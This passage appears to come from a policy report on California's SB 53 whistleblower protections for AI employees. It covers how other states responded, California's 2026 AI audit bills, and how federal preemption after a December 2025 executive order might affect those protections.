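SB 53's whistleblower section has not become a model for other states so far. New York copied much of the rest of the law but not this section, and no other state appears to have enacted California's definition of a covered employee. The San Francisco Public Press had warned that the law would set a precedent for other states, and the law's critics feared that it would become a template that favoured the industry. Bullock and Arnold cited similar bills in Illinois and Colorado, but both predate the September 2025 amendments. The Colorado bill would have protected AI employees with reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities posed "a substantial risk to public safety or security", which is broader than California's final wording.

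California does not appear to have amended the whistleblower section in its 2026 session, though Newsom signed many other AI bills. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlighted AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, with independent organisations to verify it. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, reported that Newsom signed two bills that encourage more monitoring of AI models.

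The new audit system could bring back some of the outside scrutiny that SB 53 lost when legislators removed its audit requirement. It could also make the lack of protection for contractors matter more, because more outsiders may examine AI systems and find something alarming. Newsom also signed SB 947, which forbids employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but a developer could still have a manager dismiss a product engineer for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

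### Federal action against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order meant to prevent a "patchwork" of state AI rules. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it directs the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatens to withhold broadband funding from states that do not comply. The order cannot repeal SB 53, though a court could strike the law down or Congress could override it by statute.

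The White House has since asked Congress for such a statute. Cooley advised companies in March 2026 that the California and New York laws remained in force until Congress or the courts acted. In late September, leaders of the largest AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach that favours industry self-regulation, as WilmerHale noted. As of early December 2026, it appears that Congress has not overridden SB 53 and no court has blocked it.

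If Congress acts, the effect on whistleblowers will depend on the statute's wording. A federal statute might cancel the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents but leave state employment law alone. Employees would then have no breaches of those duties to report. The ban on punishing a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger might survive, since it is in the Labor Code and does not depend on the other duties. But it applies by name to frontier developers, so a broadly worded statute could easily remove it too.

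A federal ban on state AI regulation would probably leave general whistleblower laws such as California's Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 in force, because neither mentions AI. In that case, AI employees in New York could still report dangers that break no law, while those in California might have only their older right to report violations. Congress could avoid that result by expressly preserving state protections, as it did for railway workers. OSHA's text of the railway law provides that nothing in its whistleblower section preempts any other federal or state safeguard against retaliation.
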